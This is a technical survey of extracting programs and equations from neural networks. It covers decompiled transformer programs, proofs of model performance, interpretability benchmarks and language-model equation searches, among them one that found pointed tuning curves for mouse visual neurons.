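| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "(" or end |
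| start ( | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | "(" or ")" |
| start (( | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | "(" or ")" |
| start (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | "(" or ")" |
| start (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | "(" or end |

The number of open brackets is the difference between the two bracket shares, divided by the share of the start marker. The marker occurs once, so dividing by its share turns shares into counts. After "((((" there are 4 open brackets, and only ")" is allowed.

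A reader could not learn any of this from the four lines of code. The rule is inside `element_wise_op`, which is still a small neural network, and finding it required plotting the network's inputs and outputs. Learned components like this are common in the recovered programs, where the library could replace only 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the MLP functions. A program for sorting numbers has just five lines, but one of them refers to a matrix with at least 22,500 entries.

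### Which models yielded a program

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that performed best on the longer inputs.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Model coped with longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (rules for valid strings) | 17 | 14 | 9 |

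The successes include sorting, counting up from one number to another and copying a string without repeated tokens. The three algorithmic failures are copying with repeats, binary addition and deciding whether the number of ones is even. The models trained on these three tasks also failed on longer inputs. This fits an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs.

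Three of the eight failures among the formal languages follow the same pattern. In the other five, which are harder to interpret, the model generalised well, but its outputs changed too much when the researchers held the normalisation constant. For example, the method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but not for three. A depth of three is unlikely to be the only one that lacks a short program, so a failed decompilation may reflect a limit of the method.

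Poor behaviour on long inputs does not explain all the failures either. The researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs, and looked for programs that only had to match them on the shorter inputs. Three of the six still did not yield a program.

### Earlier programs from recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had already extracted Python programs from recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one element at a time and update a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the elements so far.

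MIPS searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, then looks for clusters in its hidden states. It interprets the clusters as bits or whole numbers and searches for the shortest formulas that connect inputs, states and outputs. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry bit. The resulting program uses the familiar method of adding column by column.

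MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs alone, solved 30.

MIPS reads whole numbers from hidden states by finding an evenly spaced grid that fits them. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Numbers arranged around a circle generally do not fit such a grid. MIPS recovered a running sum modulo 3, but not modulo 4 through 8. A circular arrangement could explain those failures, but so could noise in the hidden states.

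### What a shorter explanation costs

Pruning trades accuracy for a shorter program, but lines of code are a poor measure of length because one line can contain a matrix of any size. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) instead measures the computation needed to prove that a model performs well. A good explanation should reduce that computation without weakening the proof's guarantee.

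"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

The models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. If the input is 33, 32, 32, 32, the 33 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53% of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the least favourable order instead of checking each one. More generally, a proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

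| Proof | Understanding it uses | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model has three separate parts, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention rises with size | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The first saving cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next cuts it by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The models themselves are still 99.9% accurate, and the lower figures are the accuracy that the explanation is enough to guarantee.

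The guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for models whose attention scores came closer to depending on size alone. This accounted for at most 41% of the variation.

A weak guarantee does not show that an explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, and the errors were small, but they could not rule out that the errors would all add up. Assuming this worst case reduced the guarantee to almost nothing, although the real combined error was far smaller than the worst case. Such a proof is a much harder standard than the patching tests on GPT-J's number helix, which measured only an average effect.

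Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder. The proof moves through the model one layer at a time:

errorₗ ≤ Kₗ · errorₗ₋₁ + new errorₗ

K is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply a difference in its input. If K were 2 for every layer, ten layers could multiply an early error by about a thousand. New errors arise partly because several features affect the same neuron, while the proof treats each neuron as if only its largest feature were active. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature supplies on average 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Adding a training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

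The guarantees are informative for individual MLP layers but not yet for a whole model, even a story-writing one with 33 million parameters. Such proofs may have particular difficulty with curves. The features that cover a curve overlap, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku two are active for most character counts. If both affect the same neuron, keeping only the larger one discards information about the position between them. A proof that treated the curve as a single object might avoid this loss.

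### When two programs are the same explanation

Two programs can look different and still describe the same computation. For example, MIPS produced two programs for a network that adds up the last five numbers, and both give correct sums. One contains the line `next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480`, where the other has `next_b = a`. Michaud and colleagues got the second program after simplifying the network's hidden state, mostly by a linear change of coordinates.

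Programs that behave the same can also work differently. Huang and colleagues took two snapshots of the same model as it learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. Both were at least 99.7% accurate even on the longest inputs. The earlier snapshot's program looks for the current token and the previous token separately and adds the results, while the later snapshot's program builds a joint code for every sequence of three tokens. Comparing code is therefore too strict a test of whether two explanations agree, and comparing outputs is too lenient.

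Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every model, so they estimate equivalence from samples, without needing to know what either interpretation is:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task.
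2. Measure how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's.
3. Count how often a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If the two models work in the same way, a model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the count over n rounds of two comparisons each. It is 1 when the count is exactly half and 0 when a model is always closer to its own variant.

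Sun and Toneva tested the score on models that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs for the task, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 models from each. Models from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

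They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models complete such sentences in one way and Pythia models in another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. But making the variants required knowing which parts of each model matter for the task, and finding those parts is a large share of the work of interpretation.

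A linear comparison treats a circle and an ellipse as the same shape, which seems right when comparing how models represent a quantity. But it could miss differences in how two models use that shape. If one model added months by rotating around a circle and another added in base 10, as Llama 3.1 8B does, their activations on the month's name might look alike. To detect the difference, the comparison would have to include the layers that do the addition.

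### Continuous quantities and larger models

The recovered programs are partly continuous. The bracket checker works with fractions, and the differences it relies on can be small. After 150 tokens with one bracket open, the shares of opening and closing brackets differ by only 1/150. MIPS failed on all three tasks that require finding the most common number so far, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to networks that store continuous values. Huang and colleagues recovered a program for the most common bit from all ten models trained with different random seeds, because their language has averaging built in.

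These programs treat input numbers such as 17 and 18 as unrelated names, so any information about their size has to come from the matrices. In the sorting program, the matrix gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the scores fall off beyond that, so each row is in effect a tuning curve. If the rows are roughly shifted copies of each other, a short formula based on the difference between two numbers could replace most of the 22,500 entries. The rule that Gross and colleagues found, a rise of 1.24 per unit, similarly replaces most of the entries in a 64-by-64 table.

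A program could thus describe the steps while formulas or plots describe the quantities inside them. The program would not show whether the model stores its numbers along a line or a helix, because the translation absorbs that geometry into the matrices. Researchers also cannot yet compare such a program with GPT-J's helix for addition, because the addition model that Huang and colleagues trained got only half its answers right even on short inputs.

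Applying the method to a large language model would be much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a matrix relating every token to every other would have ten billion entries. The constant normalisation may be less of a problem, since earlier researchers fine-tuned language models as large as GPT-2 XL to work without layer normalisation, with little loss of performance. However, the extracted program would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

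These small transformers differ from language models mainly because each learned a single task, while a language model learns many at once. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but suggest that such a model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do the same in large language models, which is some evidence for the suggestion.

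## Benchmarks in which the right equation or program is known

When researchers extract a program from a trained network, they have no known correct program to compare it with. A benchmark can provide one by hiding the code of a known function from a language model and asking the model to work out what the function does.

### FIND

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions built to resemble parts of neural networks. The explainer never sees a function's code. It chooses inputs, runs the function on them and writes an explanation based on the outputs.

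A thousand of the functions take numbers. Most are single textbook functions such as a straight line or a sine, and 15% combine two of them. Some have added noise, and some are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula. Others return near-constant random values over part of their range, to test whether the explainer detects exceptions. Another thousand functions change strings, for example by reversing them. The rest take words. Some score how closely a word relates to a concept such as road transport, and others look up facts such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one continent.

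For a numeric function, the explainer must provide a description in words, the limits of any interval where the function behaves differently, and Python code. The researchers run the code on inputs from −128 to 128 and calculate a normalised error:

error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

Here f is the hidden function, g is the explainer's code and E is the average over the test inputs. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. For string functions, the code must return exactly the right output on ten test strings.

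To test a description in words, the researchers give it to a second language model along with three input-output pairs. One pair comes from the hidden function and two come from other functions, and the second model has to pick the one that matches the description. These are the scores for GPT-4:

| Functions | Test | GPT-4 choosing all inputs itself | GPT-4 starting from ten example inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
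| Numbers | Code | 33% | not given |
| Strings | Code | 23% | not given |
| Strings | Words | 82% | not given |
| Concepts | Words | 56% | 89% |
| Facts | Words | 78% | 92% |

Two Llama-2 models scored 33% on strings, the score expected from guessing on the test of words. The examples helped most with concepts. Without them, an explainer tends to start with words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to, say, *The New York Times*.

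### How one explanation can pass and fail

The gap between 82% and 23% on string functions arises because the two tests use different criteria for explanations. One of FIND's functions moves the last letter of a string one place along the alphabet and then reverses the string, so "apple" becomes "applf" and then "flppa". If an explainer describes this function as "reverses the string" and writes the matching code, the code will return "elppa" for "apple" and will be wrong for every other word too.

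In the word test, the second model might have to choose between "flppa", "APPLE" and "bpple" as the output for "apple". Only "flppa" looks like a reversed word, so the incomplete description passes every time. This test measures whether the second model can use a description to distinguish a function from unrelated ones. The yes-or-no test for SAE feature labels is similar.

The code test is stricter but can also miss errors. A program that is wrong on 5% of strings would still pass a test on ten random strings about 60% of the time.

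### A fall in the wrong place

Schwettmann and colleagues print GPT-4's full investigation of one numeric function:

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

The function stays at 9.7 on the left, falls smoothly around x = 5.7 and stays at 0.7 on the right. GPT-4 sensibly began by trying the two ends of the range, where it found the two levels, and then ran the function on every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs showed the fall between about x = 4 and x = 8. But GPT-4 reported a value of 9.7 up to −6, a non-linear decrease "with some noise" from −6 to 0, although there was no noise, and 0.7 after that. Its code uses a quadratic curve for the middle, which a comment describes as an assumption.

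| x | Hidden function | GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9.67 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

On evenly spaced inputs, this code has a normalised error of about 0.04, which would count as a success. The code gets the two flat parts right, and they make up most of the range. A sudden step at 5.7 would have an even lower error, about 0.001, although it leaves out the gradual middle, which is often the most informative part of a tuning curve.

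The error formula is also lenient because it divides by the function's average square, while R² uses the variation around the mean. If a function oscillates between 9 and 11, the answer "always 10" has an error of 0.005 but an R² of 0. So GPT-4 failed on two thirds of the numeric functions even under a fairly lenient rule.

### What newer models recover

These scores date from 2023, and there seems to be no published rerun of FIND with models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar recent test is IO2CodeBench, which Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, built from hidden programs. The model receives a fixed set of inputs and outputs, with no function name or description, and its program must pass every held-out case. One problem includes these examples:

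```
f(4) = [2, 2]    f(12) = [2, 2, 3]    f(30) = [2, 3, 5]
```

The hidden program finds prime factors. A program with a separate line for each example would fit every example but fail on f(9). When asked directly, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 32%, 31% and 36% of the problems, averaged over four levels. Dong and colleagues then put each model inside a search that tries constants first, then conditions, then loops, and penalises long programs and copied examples. This raised the scores to 59%, 55% and 57%.

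Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so it matters which inputs an explainer tries. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, have a language model write many candidate programs, then query the input whose output should narrow them down most. They tested this on 1,114 hidden Python functions, with at most 30 examples for each. Starting from ten examples, Qwen2.5-32B found 42% of the functions, compared with 30% when it chose its own queries and decided when to stop. They tested only small open models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. The models were also overconfident, in that the behaviour a model rated most probable was correct far less often than that probability implied.

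In *RevengeBench* (2026), Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues hid 75 programs that play games such as poker, some of them more than 400 lines long. Twelve models watched the programs play, could design opponents to probe them, and wrote code meant to choose the same moves. A simple starting program behaves differently from the hidden one, and the score is the share of that difference that the new code removes. GPT-5 removed 72% and the weakest model 34%. But no model matched more than 7 of the 75 programs almost perfectly, so a high average can again conceal many local errors.

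Rahmani and colleagues also gave the models prose summaries instead of records of play. Without probing, GPT-5's average distance from the correct moves hardly changed, from 0.16 to 0.17, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.23 to 0.35. In one game, Halite, both models did better with the summaries. Prose can evidently help by leaving out clutter, but it may also leave out details that a weaker model needs to write accurate code.

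### How a language model searches for an equation

Writing a single answer is a poor way to find an equation, because the form and the constants both have to be right. *LLM-SR*, by Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), divides the work between a language model and an ordinary optimiser:

1. The language model reads a short description of the problem and its variables and writes several short Python functions with placeholders for the constants. Each of these is a skeleton.
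2. The optimiser finds the constants that make each skeleton fit the data best.
3. The program scores each skeleton by its mean squared error and stores those that improve on earlier ones. It keeps several separate collections so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.
4. It puts a few good skeletons into the next prompt, with a preference for short ones, and the language model writes new versions.

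On the seven activations of the weekday unit, such a search might go through these skeletons:

| Skeleton | Fitted constants | R² |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ + p₁d | 0.56, −0.08 | 0.17 |
| p₀ · exp(−(d − p₁)²/p₂) | 1.06, 2, 1.6 | 0.98 |
| max(0, p₀ · cos(2π(d − p₁)/p₂)) | 1, 2, 7 | 1 |

The second skeleton is a single hill, and the third is a cosine that repeats every week. A little noise in the data could erase the difference between their scores. If day 9 means the following Wednesday, the hill predicts almost no activation and the cosine predicts the maximum. One week of data cannot show which prediction is right, so the choice would depend on the language model's background knowledge or on further measurements.

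Shojaee and colleagues used language models as weak as GPT-3.5 to find better equations than conventional search programs did, particularly for inputs outside the fitted range. A language model can also direct a conventional program's search instead of writing the equations itself. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the conventional program PySR on its own made 92% of its predictions to within 10% on a set of physics formulas. The figure was 96% when a language model directed PySR's search and 89% when a language model wrote the equations. Directing also took about a fifth as many tokens as writing. The scores varied a good deal, so the ranking is less certain than the reduction in tokens.

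Other versions change how the search compares candidates. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, keep a population of programs and weight each one by how probable it makes the data across a range of constants, instead of using only the best-fitting constants. A flexible program that fits well at only one setting of its constants therefore receives less weight.

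Coding agents can now run the whole search from written instructions. In *automodel*, Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026) used such instructions to have Claude Code search for a formula that gives how common galaxies of each mass are. They scored formulas by description length, which adds the misfit to the amount of information needed to state the constants and the formula. One of the agent's formulas scored better than the best published one on two versions of the survey data, with 19 operators instead of 23. The instructions require a final check on evidence the search did not use, since the best of many candidates will look better than it is. Nobody knows the correct formula for galaxies, or for the mouse neurons to which other researchers have applied a similar search.

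### Ruling out remembered formulas

A language model can also "discover" an equation that it has read. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that their search solved well-known physics problems in fewer than 20 rounds, which suggested recall. They therefore invented variants, such as an oscillator that obeys

dv/dt = F sin(ωx) − αv³ − βx³ − γxv − x cos x

where x is the position, v the speed and the other letters are constants.

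Their later benchmark, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the benchmark's two ways of keeping models from recalling the answer. One solves a known law for a different variable, and the other combines familiar terms with invented ones. The methods compared in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found the right form in fewer than 10% of cases.

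The most recent results come from SciLaws-Bench, which Huang, Liu and colleagues built from 118 research problems (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, 2026). They measured recall directly by giving each of fourteen models only the names and meanings of the variables and asking five times for the published formula. A model that gave the correct formula at least three times was counted as recalling it. All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and none recalled it for 46.

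In one half of the benchmark, the researchers change a published law, for example by adding a term, and build a noisy simulator that follows the new law. The model chooses which experiments to run in the simulator. On problems where every model had recalled the published formula, the models recovered the published part 92% of the time on average, versus 61% where none had. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they had recalled the original. The best model, GPT-6, recovered 42% of the complete laws, and 39% where no model had recalled the formula. Recall can therefore explain much of the success with published formulas, but not GPT-6's success with the new terms.

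The other half uses real data and checks both whether a proposed law fits and whether it makes scientific sense. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law was also the more valid one only 54% of the time, close to chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. GPT-5.4-mini also often submitted a formula that fit worse than another it had tested. GPT-6 did this much less.

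These results are relevant to proposals to have language models write formulas for thousands of features. A familiar form such as a circle deserves some suspicion when the model may have read that networks use circles. Someone would also have to work out what each formula means. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this point about physics, where a search can return a short, correct equation that doesn't reveal the concept behind it.

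### A simulated zebrafish

A program can also predict activity almost perfectly and have the wrong mechanism, as Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) showed in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*. They used a simulated larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving stripes. Its circuit has 36 units whose every connection is known. In one early layer, a unit's activity h changes at each step according to

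h(t) = (1 − α) · h(t − 1) + α · input

where α is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 while the fish swims. If the input stops, the activity halves in about 69 steps at rest and 346 steps while swimming.

The researchers recorded the units under four patterns of stripes. They used three to build and test models and kept the fourth for a final test. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and revised Python programs that predict the next 256 steps of activity, and a tree search decided which programs to develop further. In the first search, Gemini could write any program that updates the activity one step at a time. In the second, the researchers also told it which connections exist and how the layers are arranged, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit.

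| Test | Best program from the free search | Best program from the constrained search |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of familiar stripes | Error almost ten times lower than standard forecasting methods | Also accurate |
| Unfamiliar pattern of stripes | Error rises sharply | Stays accurate |
| Effect of each unit on the others | Invents connections within one layer and misses many of its real inputs | Correct signs and relative strengths |
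| All units pushed to high activity, then released | False oscillations and wrong rates of decay | Follows the true decay closely |

The free search found shortcuts that work for the three familiar patterns. Its code was also hard to relate to the circuit because it made its predictions in 256 dimensions that correspond to nothing in the fish. The constrained program reduced the error in the connections more than thirtyfold and the error after a push more than fivefold.

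In a separate test, the researchers ran the true circuit without its visual input, and it predicted the activity worse than a simple average of past activity. Without input the circuit settles to rest, whereas the recorded activity continues because the stripes keep moving. Ranking by prediction error would have rejected the correct mechanism, so an explanation of a unit also needs to include whatever drives it.

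Lueckmann and colleagues gave their second search correct information about the wiring, which biologists often lack. Researchers have all the weights of an artificial network, and methods that decompile a transformer start from them. A search that uses only inputs and activations ignores the weights. The zebrafish result is a good reason to restrict such a search to the network's actual connections, although the zebrafish circuit is tiny compared with a language model.

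### Agents that run code and report in prose

Some interpretability agents already experiment on real features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, in which one agent looks for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages. A second agent proposes an explanation and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model, scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it, up to four times.

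The agent's result is a sentence. For one feature in a Gemma-2 model, a single attempt gave "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised version was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", which adds that the language is French. If several explanations score equally well, the agent reports that the feature may have more than one meaning.

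Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These win rates are not evidence of improvement, because up to four revisions compete with one original. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Comparing the original with only the final revision, on new prompts, would be a fairer test.

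*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) evaluates agents on research with sparse autoencoders, scoring activation selectivity, activation rank and causal steering. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.41 overall, ahead of three other recent models. The benchmark's seven measures mostly test whether a feature separates matching prompts from other text, or whether the explanation is coherent. None tests whether the explanation predicts how strongly the feature activates as a quantity changes. An agent could therefore investigate one of the character-counting features and get full credit for the explanation "text in the middle of a line".

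Getting more than a sentence from such agents would not require a new kind of system. FIND already prompts for code alongside the description, and InterpAgent records its prompts and the activations they produce. To draw a tuning curve, InterpAgent would need prompts that vary one quantity in small steps, instead of matching and non-matching groups.

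## Equations and sentences written by language models for visual neurons

Language models have also written explanations for real neurons, for which nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, Tilbury, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used one to search for an equation that describes cells in mouse primary visual cortex (V1). They could still test the equation against a second kind of measurement that the search had not used. Lad and colleagues used a language model to describe monkeys' visual neurons in English, and tested the descriptions by generating images from them.

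### A puzzle about a single angle

Kenneth Harris and his colleagues at University College London recorded 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice looking at nearly 3,000 natural scenes. They found many more patterns of activity than early recordings, which had suggested that activity in the visual cortex varies along only a few dimensions. Those early experiments used few or very simple images and recorded few neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019). When Harris's team ranked the principal components by variance, the variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar fall in macaque monkeys, though from only 166 neurons.

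Natural scenes produce many patterns of neural activity, as expected, because they differ in many ways. Gratings (drifting stripes) that differ only in angle give the neurons just one quantity to represent. Yet the variance of the nth component still falls as a power of n, at about n⁻⁴, so even late components carry a measurable share.

The standard equations for single neurons describe smooth bumps such as the Gaussian, exp(−θ²), where θ is the difference between the angle of the stripes and the angle the neuron prefers. (This formula omits the bump's height and width.) These equations predict instead that the variance in a population of such neurons falls exponentially from one component to the next, so a handful of components should hold nearly all of it. The laboratory had been unable to find an equation that matched both the single cells and the population, according to The Transmitter's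 *How to collaborate with AI*, a first-person account of the project.

### The search

As in the equation search of Shojaee and colleagues, a language model repeatedly revised short Python programs based on their scores. Here each program took a neuron's parameters and predicted its response to a stimulus. The prompts also included plots showing where earlier attempts missed the real tuning curves. Unlike a single score, a plot can show that a curve fits everywhere except at its peak. Harris (2025) adds that the model explained in its code comments how it had used the plots.

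The search ran for 45 minutes, tried a few hundred candidates and cost $8.25 in tokens. Its best equation added a few features to the Gaussian, and the most important was an adjustable exponent p in place of the 2:

f(θ) = exp(−|θ|^p)

Scientists in other fields know this function as the stretched exponential, but neuroscientists had not been using it for tuning curves. For most of the mouse cells, the best value of p was close to 1, which gives the curve a pointed peak. If a Gaussian and a pointed curve both fall to half their height 30° from the peak, then at 5° the Gaussian is at 98% of its height and the pointed curve is at 89%.

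The new equation fitted single cells only modestly better than the old one, because it improved the fit only near the peak. But it predicted the variances of the whole population almost perfectly, even though the search had never used them as a score. This makes the variances a better test than held-out recordings of the same cells, because an equation can predict those recordings by matching the average shape and still get the peak wrong.

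### Why a pointed peak takes up many dimensions

Suppose that all the neurons in a large population have the same tuning curve f, and that their preferred angles cover the circle evenly. Real populations often come close to this. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* lists cells that track an animal's location or heading, and cells tuned to numbers. The variances then follow in three steps:

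1. A symmetric tuning curve is a sum of waves, f(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + … A neuron that prefers the angle φ has the same curve shifted by φ. Since cos n(θ − φ) = cos nθ · cos nφ + sin nθ · sin nφ, each wave gives the population's activity two perpendicular directions. These pairs are the principal components, and the variance along them is proportional to cₙ².
2. Near the peak, exp(−|θ|^p) is roughly 1 − |θ|^p. Only the sharp part of a curve contributes much to fast waves, because smooth variation cancels out over many cycles. To see how much of wave n there is in |θ|^p, substitute u = nθ into the integral of |θ|^p cos nθ. The power supplies a factor of n^−p and the change of variable another n^−1, so cₙ falls as n^−(p+1).
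3. Squaring cₙ gives a variance that falls as n^−2(p+1). At p = 1, this is n⁻⁴, as in the recordings.

The second step fails for the Gaussian because θ² is smooth at zero. The constant in front of n^−(p+1) contains the factor sin(πp/2), which is zero at p = 2, so the power law disappears and something much smaller remains.

For the two curves that fall to half their height at 30°, the exact variances are easy to calculate if the tails wrap around the circle. The table gives them relative to the first wave:

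| Wave | Gaussian (p = 2) | Pointed curve (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.000000003 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | about 10⁻³⁴ | 0.00005 |

The Gaussian has more variance in the slow waves and almost none in the fast ones. The pointed curve's variance falls by a factor of 15.6 between waves 10 and 20, close to the 2⁴ = 16 that the power law predicts. A narrower Gaussian would spread its variance over more waves, but the variance would still drop after them.

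Karkada and colleagues' theory of word embeddings uses the same mathematics, because a co-occurrence curve that falls exponentially also has a pointed peak. The variances in their theory fall as n⁻² because this curve directly describes the similarity between words. In the mouse, the similarity between two population responses comes from multiplying pairs of tuning curves, which doubles the exponent.

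Every p below 2 gives a power law, but the shape of the peak depends on p. Below 1, the curve has a cusp whose sides become infinitely steep. At 1, it has a corner, and between 1 and 2 it looks rounded but has infinite curvature at the top. Measured variances that fell as n⁻⁵ would point to p = 1.5, which would be hard to distinguish from p = 2 in a plot of one noisy cell.

Tilbury and colleagues proved that a population cannot represent a simple stimulus in this high-dimensional way if its tuning curves are perfectly smooth. But the sharp points this requires could in principle be anywhere on the curve. The cut-off cosine of the weekday unit has a round peak and two corners where it reaches zero, and a full circle of such units would also have variances that fall as n⁻⁴. The population data therefore show that the curves have sharp points, and the fits to single cells show that these are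 at the peaks. SAE features cannot have negative strengths, so many of their tuning curves probably have corners at zero. The same power law in a language model would therefore be poor evidence of pointed peaks.

The choice of format also matters here. A cubic spline could follow each cell's responses closely, but it would round off the peak, so the predicted variances would eventually fall as n⁻⁸.

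### What the researchers did themselves

The language model wrote and improved the equations. The researchers chose the question, selected the data, designed the score and recognised why the result mattered. They already knew that a high-dimensional code requires tuning curves that are not smooth, but they had not told the model. The model arrived at pointed peaks because these fitted the cells slightly better.

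Harris makes clear that they also proved the exponent 2(p+1) and modelled what the sharp peaks are good for and how a circuit might produce them. *AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*, a conference poster from the same university, describes both. In simulations, a weighted sum of the pointed responses could tell very similar angles apart, but a weighted sum of smooth responses could not, however large the weights were.

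This may be because a readout needs the fast waves to separate two angles much closer together than the width of a tuning curve. In the table above, the tenth wave is 37 times smaller than the first for the pointed curve, but about 18,000 times smaller for the Gaussian. A readout that amplified the Gaussian's tenth wave enough to use it would also amplify any noise. Pointed peaks also change where a neuron is informative, because a pointed curve is steep right up to its peak, unlike the curves of Butts and Goldman's cricket neurons.

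The researchers modelled the circuit as a stabilised supralinear network, in which a cell's output grows faster than its input while inhibition keeps the activity under control. Such a network can turn smooth inputs into pointed outputs. This is only one possible mechanism, and a good fit to activity would not establish it, as Lueckmann and colleagues found with their simulated zebrafish. The equation itself has wider support, because it also fitted head-direction cells, which are most active when an animal faces a particular way, better than the classical formulas did.

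In the lecture slides *The neural code*, Harris argues that a simple formula can be valuable even when it fits imperfectly, because it can lead to a theory. For example, Kepler's ellipses led to Newton's law of gravitation. The tuning equation is a modest case of this. Its proof depends on a single parameter that anyone can vary, and proving anything similar about a large neural network that predicted the same responses would be much harder.

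### Sentences for monkey neurons

Lad and colleagues studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area whose cells respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Nobody can show a monkey a million pictures, so they used digital twins, which are networks trained on recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. They described each neuron as follows:

1. Run 1.2 million photographs through the digital twin and pick the 15 with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron has enough activity at rest for an image to suppress it, pick the 15 lowest as well.
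2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro write a caption for each photograph, detailed enough for someone to recreate it.
3. Give the captions for one end of the range to the language model, which writes a paragraph on what the images share, including shape, colour, size and position, and on what can vary.
4. Have the language model invent 15 new scenes that match the paragraph, and have an image generator draw them.
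5. Rotate, shift and resize the new images, run every version through the digital twin and keep the strongest response (or the weakest, for suppression).

Step 2 uses captions because current models are poor at spotting what many images have in common, especially if it is something like the angle of a contour. They compare texts more reliably.

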